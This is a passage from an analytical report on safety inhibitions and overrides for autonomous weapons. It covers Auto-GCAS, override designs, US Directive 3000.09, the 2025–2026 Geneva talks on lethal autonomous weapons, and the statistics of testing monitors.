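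An armed force that learns its opponent has removed the limits on its weapons may expect to lose if it keeps its own. In the mission example, a weapon without a monitor makes 990 correct attacks. A monitor prevents about 3% of these at the loose setting and about 13% at the middle setting. That is a modest loss for an offensive weapon, and the force also avoids some attacks on its own troops and on civilians. At the middle setting, the loss rises to 46% if the enemy pushes half of all opportunities outside the limits. Fear of an opponent without limits is therefore a stronger reason to make monitors hard to trick than to remove them.

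### Battle short and the Minuteman codes

Navies have long built overrides into their equipment. One is the battle short, a switch that bypasses protective interlocks, which cut power when something is wrong. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for electronics technicians, describes one for shipboard computers. An overheating computer normally shuts down to prevent damage, but it keeps running when the switch is on. According to the text, crews usually need this only in battle. Some of the computers also have a horn that warns of overheating.

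The switch makes sense because the interlock protects the computer, and a ship under attack is better off risking damage to the computer than doing without it. The same reasoning lay behind the assurance to the captain of the *Stark* that the ship's gun would work with its protective cut-outs overridden. An engagement inhibition protects someone else, so the crew that overrides it is not the one harmed. If one switch overrode both, a crew that only wanted to keep a hot processor running would also free its weapon to attack unfamiliar objects. Designers should therefore keep the two separate. They can still copy the horn, which keeps the warning in place after the block is removed.

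Bruce Blair, who was a launch officer for American Minuteman nuclear missiles in the 1970s, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' coded locks to eight zeros. He said the command worried more about the locks delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorised launch. He recalled a checklist that told crews to make sure no digit other than zero had been dialled in. In 2014 the Air Force denied that it had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

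No public document appears to settle whether Blair's account is true. He had first-hand experience, but he was writing some 30 years later, and the Air Force had an interest in denying the story. It is therefore weak evidence that the command disabled the locks. If it is true, the crews' superiors defeated the safeguard in advance, as a matter of routine, rather than the crews doing so under stress. An inspector who confirmed only that every missile had a lock would have missed this. An inspection of a weapon's inhibitions has to check the settings in use as well as whether the monitor is fitted.

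### A safeguard designed around the pilot's patience

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona. Air Force Magazine reports that the F-16 had carried six earlier warning systems, which often sounded too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. Warnings also could not help an unconscious pilot. According to Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, the rate of accidents per flight hour had not changed despite all six.

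Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the three principles behind Auto-GCAS in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: the system must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft.
2. Do not impede: it must not interfere with the mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

Auto-GCAS has three ranked principles, and the system's purpose comes last. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains the first as a requirement not to make safety worse. The second ranks above the third because pilots can turn Auto-GCAS off, and it can't save anyone while it is off.

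A rough calculation shows how this could work for a weapon. In the mission example, the loose, middle and strict settings prevent 6, 9 and 9.8 of every ten errors when the monitor is on. Suppose crews leave it on for 95% of attacks at the loose setting, 60% at the middle one and 30% at the strict one. If errors are equally likely whether it is on or off, the settings prevent 5.7, 5.4 and 2.9 of every ten errors, so the strictest setting protects people least. Nobody has measured these percentages for a weapon, and a buyer should measure them in field trials before choosing a threshold.

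To avoid annoying pilots, the engineers measured when a recovery would feel too early. Pilots flew at the ground at various angles and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety so the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. Lyons and colleagues use the term nuisance budget for the time between when a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment when the aircraft's best recovery would just clear the ground. Burns told Air Force Magazine that pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The system acts when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too little for a pilot but enough for a computer.

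Auto-GCAS compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and continually predicts the path a recovery would take. When that path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as the recovery approaches, so it does not surprise the pilot. Pilots can also pull harder than the computer, as the first pilot the system saved did.

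Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted Auto-GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. Its reliability, the arrows and a manoeuvre that matched the pilots' own training also helped. The pilots were based where the system was tested, and several of the researchers worked for organisations involved in developing or testing it, so ordinary squadrons may have trusted it less. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots might misuse the system by flying more aggressively if they believe it will always save them, and that the arrows could help them do so.

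The system saved two pilots within four months of its introduction in September 2014, according to Air Force Magazine. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the maker, Lockheed Martin, now credits it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also reports three F-22s saved by a simpler version that pulls up at a preset altitude. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two of its aircraft types. The counts come from the maker and the press, but each recovery is easier to verify than most prevented accidents because flight data can show that the aircraft was about to hit the ground.

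### What carries over to a weapon

Auto-GCAS has advantages that a weapon's monitor lacks. It can predict a crash with more certainty by waiting until the last moment, but a recogniser that has mislabelled an object may still be wrong after waiting. Auto-GCAS also protects the pilot who decides whether to leave it on, and it saves aircraft for the service that pays for it. One of its advocates estimated that every dollar spent on it would preserve $65 worth of aircraft, according to Air Combat Command. The force that owns a weapon saves no such money by preventing an attack on a farmer's tractor.

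The same order of priorities does not suit every weapon either. Putting "do not impede" above preventing wrong attacks might suit a ship's gun during a missile raid, but for a munition near a village it would rank the mission above the people the inhibition exists to protect. Designers of such a munition can still treat needless inhibitions as a threat to safety, because they can lead crews to switch off the monitor that protects those people.

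Weapons can use late intervention to some extent. A monitor can let the munition search, track and even begin its approach, and block the attack only if the doubt remains when the munition nears the last point at which it can abort. Some doubts will clear as the camera gets closer, and the crew will never see an inhibition for them. But intervening this late leaves no time for an operator to review the picture, each aborted dive uses up energy, and only one mechanism remains to stop a munition already heading for a possible civilian vehicle. Late intervention suits limits that the weapon can measure directly, such as distance from a boundary, better than doubts about how a target is labelled.

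### Ways to design an override

If a monitor has no override, crews may bypass it physically, which leaves no record and may disable other protections. The designs below differ mainly in how much protection one decision removes, and several can be combined.

| Design | What it does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per engagement | Frees the weapon to attack one object | The crew has to consider each object | Under pressure, approval becomes a reflex |
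| Per mission | Turns the monitor off until the mission ends | No delay during an attack | It also removes protection in places the crew had not considered |
| Time-limited | Restores the monitor after a set period | A forgotten override ends by itself | The block may return in the middle of an attack |
| Logged | Records who overrode which limit, when and why | Testers can find where the monitor trips wrongly | It acts only afterwards |
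| Two-person | Requires a second person to agree | It catches one person's slip or impulse | It takes longer, and both may have the same picture |
| None | Keeps the block whatever the crew wants | Nobody can remove it under pressure | A faulty monitor disarms the weapon |

With a per-engagement override, the number of errors blocked depends on how carefully the operator looks at each target. The operator in the mission example kept about eight of the nine errors blocked, but one who approved 95% of inhibited attacks by reflex would block fewer than one. A supervisor could not easily tell a careful operator from a careless one by counting approvals, because even a perfect operator would approve 94% of the inhibited attacks. A better check is to add recorded pictures of civilian vehicles to training sessions and count how many the operator approves.

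A time limit on an override matters most after the danger passes. Without one, a crew that turns off the monitor for a ten-minute raid and forgets to restore it leaves the gun unmonitored for the rest of an eight-hour watch. On a defensive weapon, the system should warn the crew before the override expires and let them extend it with one action, so that the weapon is not blocked again as a missile arrives. On an offensive munition that has lost its link, the override should expire with no option to extend it.

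A second person adds little if both people see the same misleading picture. Someone at another post with a different source of information, such as a person who tracks friendly aircraft, is more useful.

Override logs work best when they are used first to correct the monitor. If crews override the same limit at the same hill every day and the pictures show valid targets, the threshold or the training data probably needs to change. If commanders use the log mainly to punish, crews have a reason to leave overrides out. Investigators still need the log after a wrong attack, so a force has to decide beforehand who may read it and for what purpose.

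For a ship's gun, a time-limited override that leaves the warning on is probably best, because the crew needs the gun at once and can restore the monitor after the raid. For a munition that hunts vehicles, a logged override for each engagement, limited to the monitor that tripped, lets an operator with better information correct a needless inhibition without turning off the other monitors. Having no override is easiest to defend for limits that seldom trip by mistake, such as the edge of the permitted area or a torpedo's maximum turn. If an unreliable check for unfamiliar scenes had no override, crews would probably leave the weapon behind and take one that has no monitor.

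## What directives and the law of war require, and what tests can show

The law of war places duties on everyone who plans or carries out an attack, and defence ministries set rules on what a weapon must do and how to test it. Both limit how armed forces can design inhibitions and overrides. States agreed the main legal duties long before weapons used machine learning to recognise targets, so lawyers can reasonably disagree about how far an automatic block on firing helps to meet them.

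### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take precautions to spare civilians. Under Article 57(2)(b), they must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The protocol counts defensive fire as an attack, so the rule also covers a gun that protects a base.

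Several states with advanced weapons, including the United States, have not joined the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regards a similar duty as customary law that binds every state. Under the rule in its 2005 study, each side must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. What is feasible depends on the weapon. The F-15E crew over Serbia could divert their bomb by video link, but if a munition has no link, only something built into it can stop the attack.

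An automatic inhibition arguably counts towards the duty because the article requires the attack to stop but does not specify how. A commander who launches a munition with a working inhibition has arranged in advance for it to stop in certain conditions. The inhibition may also act when a person could not, since an operator can take up to a second and a half of the last few seconds to react.

The opposing argument is that the law binds people. Only people can judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, because that depends on the target's value and who is near it, and a monitor that checks position or image familiarity measures neither. Facts also have to become apparent to someone, and if a weapon reports nothing, nothing new becomes apparent to its commander. A force could therefore seem to escape the duty by buying weapons that detect very little.

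Article 57(2)(a) weakens this last objection because it adds duties that apply before the attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military, and must take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. A commander who chooses a blind weapon when a better one is available may breach these duties, regardless of what becomes apparent later.

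The duty to verify is also the duty that an inhibition fits best. A monitor tripping while the weapon is over snow is evidence that the recogniser's label is unreliable, not that the vehicle below is a tractor, so the duty to cancel may not yet have arisen. But if that label was the attacker's only verification, the attacker no longer has good grounds for the attack, and the inhibition prevents it.

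Some changes would not trigger a monitor. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. A recogniser could label the bus correctly, in conditions it was tested for, and the attack would still be wrong. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because these are much less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes.

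An inhibition can therefore help an attacker comply with Article 57, but it may not be enough on its own. Commanders who count on one also need to know before launch which conditions it detects and how often it fails to trip.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy comes close to requiring a fallback. Under the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, weapons are to complete an engagement within a time, an area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from its operator before continuing. The 2012 version had a narrower rule.

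| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | End the engagement, or "seek" operator input before continuing | End the engagement, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| What testing, training and doctrine must do | "Ensure" that weapons behave this way | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
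| What senior reviewers must do before development | "Ensure" that the design meets the rule | "Verify" that it does |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" closes a possible loophole. Under the old wording, a munition that requested operator input and received no reply could arguably continue, because it had sought input. It must now receive that input before continuing.

The wider list of limits is an improvement, but the rule protects people only if someone sets the right limits. Suppose a commander launches a munition with a limit of 30 minutes and a mapped area, and it arrives over snow, which its testers never tried. It is within both limits, so it can attack without breaking the rule. If the commander had also limited it to bare ground, it would have to end the engagement or ask an operator. "Environmental constraints" is broad enough to cover validated conditions, but the directive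 does not require anyone to turn the test record into a list of limits that the weapon checks in flight.

The rule also does not cover what happens after an engagement ends. A munition that breaks off its attack and crashes in a village has still terminated its engagement. The directive excludes mines, so it does not apply to a sea mine with a recogniser.

"Sufficient confidence" is more accurate than "ensure", because no finite number of tests can ensure how a weapon will behave, but it looks like a lower standard, and a programme under pressure could use it as one. The 2023 text doesn't apply the change consistently. Its section on testing still gives the purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, and the sentence that requires a weapon to end the engagement doesn't mention confidence. The larger gap is that the directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It assigns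 a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but states none itself.

The directive settles how to class a recogniser that works as built but is over unfamiliar ground, a question Stolte and colleagues' definitions left open. The Department of Defense defines failure as any inability to perform as intended, and lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes. Leaving validated conditions can therefore count as a failure whose probability and consequences the designers have to minimise. Under the definition, minimising them means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives. It does not mean never engaging, so a force that sets a loose threshold on a ship's gun can comply.

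Other provisions bear on validated conditions over months rather than seconds:

- Commanders must use weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and certification.
- The military services must watch for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing.
- A weapon that needed senior approval needs it again if its intended environments, targets or algorithms change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

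A munition approved for desert use might therefore need a new review before a force adopts it for the Arctic. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, which is when a force is most likely to send a weapon somewhere new. The directive's 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 version omits that restriction from its waiver paragraph, but still requires the services to review every such weapon's legality.

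The 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The president ordered an update in June 2026, and it is unclear whether the department has published it.

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 57 binds its forces by treaty. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which covers military AI in general and puts into practice the ethical principles in the ministry's 2022 AI policy. Under the principle of reliability, a system must perform as expected within acceptable limits, and the ministry must keep testing it, particularly when it moves to a new context. This is close to the idea of validated conditions, but the duty falls on the ministry and does not by itself require a weapon to stop when its surroundings change.

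### The Geneva text on deactivation

International rules could go further. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which contains the protocol on mines, has 128 parties that decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts under the convention drafted elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), lists measures that states "should" take to keep such weapons under human judgement and control. One is to ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism.

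The wording "and/or" makes this a weak safeguard. A munition satisfies it if its operator can switch it off by radio, even if nothing on board makes it harmless when the link fails. A munition that only self-destructs also satisfies it, even if it detonates wherever its battery runs out. The draft gives no failure rate, unlike the protocol on mines, and does not define "timely". A switch-off that can take ten seconds would be timely while the munition circles, but not in the last ten seconds of its dive.

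Under other clauses, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon undertakes autonomously. They should also test weapons, including in realistic simulations, so that the people responsible understand what the weapons can and cannot do. None of these clauses requires a weapon to detect that it is operating outside the conditions in which it was tested.

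The clause that best fits silent operation bans the use of a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. A commander who sends a weapon into untested conditions, with no monitor to stop it, would struggle to show that its effects could be anticipated. The ICRC treats the ban as an application of the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks, so the argument does not depend on states adopting the new text.

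The deactivation clause was still in the draft in the last week of talks. In a statement delivered on 1 September 2026, published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the organisation listed four parts of paragraph 36 that states should keep:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command;
- limits on scale, targets, time, space and number of engagements;
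- assurance that only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

States adopted the report by consensus a few days later. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) dates the adoption to 4 September, while Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* dates the agreement to 5 September. According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair had proposed to "stop the clock" on the last day. Diplomats do this to keep a late meeting officially on its final date, which probably explains the difference.

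It is unconfirmed whether the deactivation clause survived those last hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes. The final version lost its references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The article does not list deactivation among the cuts, which is weak evidence that the clause remains. On the last day, Türkiye's delegate referred to a clause on mission parameters as 36(d), but that clause came third in both the December draft and Human Rights Watch's list, with deactivation fourth. This may mean the paragraph changed, or the delegate or the transcript may have the letter wrong.

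Even if the clause survived, the loss of "design and development" would weaken it, because engineers have to build a self-neutralising mechanism into a munition and cannot add one by changing how a crew uses it. The loss of "reliability" matters as much. The ICRC had wanted to keep the requirements for adequate predictability and reliability in the functions that identify, select and engage targets, and for testing in realistic and variable environments, because without them human control would mean little.

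The definition adopted in Geneva may cover some fallback modes. It applies to a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by an operator, in a way that results in loss of life. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent. The American exemption from senior review depends on intended modes, so a drone that could select its own targets only because of a software oversight might qualify for the exemption and still fall within the Geneva definition.

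The definition may also reach a monitor that is not on the weapon. EJIL: Talk! argues that earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with a weapon, whereas the new wording covers components that merely operate together with it, such as a weather station that supplies a missile battery with nonessential data. On a broad reading, states might have to include such components in the legal reviews of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. If a munition's monitor checked its camera against a weather feed, lawyers might have to review the feed as well. The chair thought the new wording meant much the same as the old.

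States also differ on how much control a person must keep during an attack, and this affects any fallback that runs without an operator. In the United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase. It also understood the clause on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person has already authorised. A munition that returns home by itself would fit this reading. Self-protection is more troubling, since it could include the lethal self-defence in Scharre's fail-dangerous rule.

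### The November 2026 conference

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that states there agreed to two more years of work. A group of experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The group has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and that states settled on "develop".

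The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Reuters reports that both prefer national guidelines, and that Washington had sought flexibility in the September text on how people exercise judgement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Israel was also opposed and that around 100 countries favoured binding rules. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. The talks required consensus, so neither level of support was enough to adopt binding rules.

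The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants a binding instrument that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down", according to Yeni Safak. The coalition wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. Under either proposal, a weapon that keeps attacking in untested conditions would be hard to defend as lawful. An inhibition that made the weapon's effects predictable again might bring it back within the rules, but its makers would have to show this by testing.

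National guidelines are quicker to write than a treaty and can be more detailed, as the American directive is. Governments can also change them quickly, and the United States dropped its rule on lost communications in 2023 without any other state having a say. A treaty would be harder to weaken, but one that needs the agreement of the United States and Russia may add little to their own policies.

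### What 299 trials can support

None of these texts specifies how reliably a weapon must hold fire when required in order to pass testing. In 2025, the Pentagon's research and engineering office issued a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, but it is not binding. Statistics can at least give "sufficient confidence" a definite meaning.

Suppose testers put a monitor through n situations outside the weapon's limits and it trips every time. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p once

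(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 1%, testers need at least 299 trials with no misses, as in King and colleagues' calculation for duds. If they decide beforehand to allow one miss, they need 473, and if they allow two, 628.

A monitor that always trips would pass this test but prevent the weapon from ever firing. Testers therefore also need trials inside the limits, at the same threshold setting. If a monitor trips on 30 of 300 such trials, its true rate of needless trips is probably between about 7% and 14%. In the mission example, with 950 opportunities inside the limits, that would be about 65 to 130 needless trips.

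It is hard to get through 299 trials without a miss. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, would pass such a test only 22% of the time. Even one that misses 0.1% would fail about one test in four. Manufacturers will therefore want to try again after a failure, but repeated attempts undermine the claim that a pass supports. A monitor that misses exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. Buyers should ask how many tests a monitor failed before it passed.

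Some monitors could pass without needing much luck. A position check with a working receiver might go through thousands of simulated boundary crossings without a miss. Monitors that judge whether an image is familiar miss far more often. Rainey and colleagues' networks, which flagged at most 32% of real radar images, would miss about 200 of 299. The monitor in the mission example would miss about 30.

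### Trials that are not independent

The calculation assumes that each trial is a separate draw, but test flights produce images in groups. Suppose testers fly ten sorties over snow and collect 30 images on each. Images from the same sortie share a sun angle, a snow depth and a camera, so a monitor that catches one will probably catch them all. If every sortie's images succeed or fail together, the test contains ten trials and supports only the claim that the miss rate is at most 26%. Counting the images as 300 trials would make that limit about 26 times too low.

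Flying more sorties costs more, and a one-way munition does not come back. Testers can avoid some of the expense by carrying the seeker under an ordinary aircraft and recording the monitor's response without firing anything. These flights do not test whether tripping the monitor blocks the dive, or whether the munition then reaches its fallback. If separate tests support limits of 1% each for missing the condition, failing to block the dive and failing to complete the fallback, the whole chain could fail up to 3% of the time. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, confidence in the 3% figure could be as low as 85%, because any of the three limits could be wrong.

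### Only the departures that testers tried

A result without misses applies only to the mixture of conditions tested. If 299 trials are split evenly among six kinds of departure, such as snow, fog, dust, a steep viewing angle, a damaged lens and an unfamiliar type of vehicle, each kind gets about 50. Fifty trials without a miss support an upper limit of about 6% on the miss rate for that kind. Supporting a 1% limit for each kind takes 299 trials per kind, or 1,794 in total. The six kinds also form 15 pairs, such as snow with fog, and running 299 trials for each kind and each pair takes 6,279.

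An uneven mixture of test conditions can hide a serious weakness. Suppose only ten of the 299 trials involve dust, and the monitor misses 20% of departures in dust and none elsewhere. It has about one chance in nine of completing all the trials without a miss. If it does, and a commander then takes the weapon to a dusty region, the monitor will miss about one departure in five there, even though the test report puts the miss rate below 1%.

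The calculation gives no limit for kinds of departure that nobody tried. Testers can get some evidence about these by withholding certain kinds from the developers and using them only in the final test. If a monitor catches all ten withheld kinds, that is encouraging, because its developers could not have tuned it to them. But the number of trials is then ten, however many images each kind contains, which again supports a limit no lower than 26%. Even this figure assumes that the ten are a random sample of everything that could happen, when they are only the ones the testers thought of, and the unfamiliar conditions that matter most may be ones that nobody thinks of.

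The 2023 directive also requires confidence that a weapon will work against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. An enemy can repeat any trick that the monitor misses. Testers can employ a team to look for such tricks, but if the team finds none in a month, that shows only that it needs more than a month to find one.

For limits that a weapon measures directly, engineers can supplement trials with analysis. Showing that a 30-minute timer works does not take 299 flights, because engineers can check the program line by line and calculate the worst delay. Trials can then focus on what analysis cannot settle, such as whether the receiver's position is correct under jamming. This is another reason to cover a suspected weakness with a limit on time, place or angle where possible, because the evidence for such a limit does not depend on guessing which scenes the weapon will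 meet.

### Testing again after an update

Test results apply only to the software version tested. If a manufacturer retrains the recogniser on new images, a monitor that uses the recogniser's internal values will behave differently, and the earlier 299 trials no longer support the claim. Rerunning the same images helps catch new faults, but the set becomes more like training data each time developers see which images failed. The full claim for the new version needs fresh trials.

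The 2023 directive requires testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy using new data, which an army facing new decoys every week would want. But it also requires testing after changes to show that critical safety features have not got worse. Ukrainian drone makers change their designs so often that there is little time to run 299 new trials in each condition.

Fallback modes add to the testing required. The directive requires tailored testing of each new or revised operating state, as its test director orders, and a change in how a weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system. The loitering munition with five modes has ten possible moves from a higher mode to a lower one, and a software update could disturb any of them. Most of these moves depend on simple triggers, such as battery level or a lost link, which automated tests can run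 through thousands of times overnight. The exception is the move that depends on image familiarity.

Designers can reduce retesting by keeping the simple limits (the clock, the boundary and the minimum pull-out height) in a separate component that recogniser updates cannot alter. The evidence for those limits then still holds after the recogniser is retrained, and only the recogniser and the familiarity monitor need new trials. Until those trials are complete, the force can keep the updated munition in its operator-designated mode.
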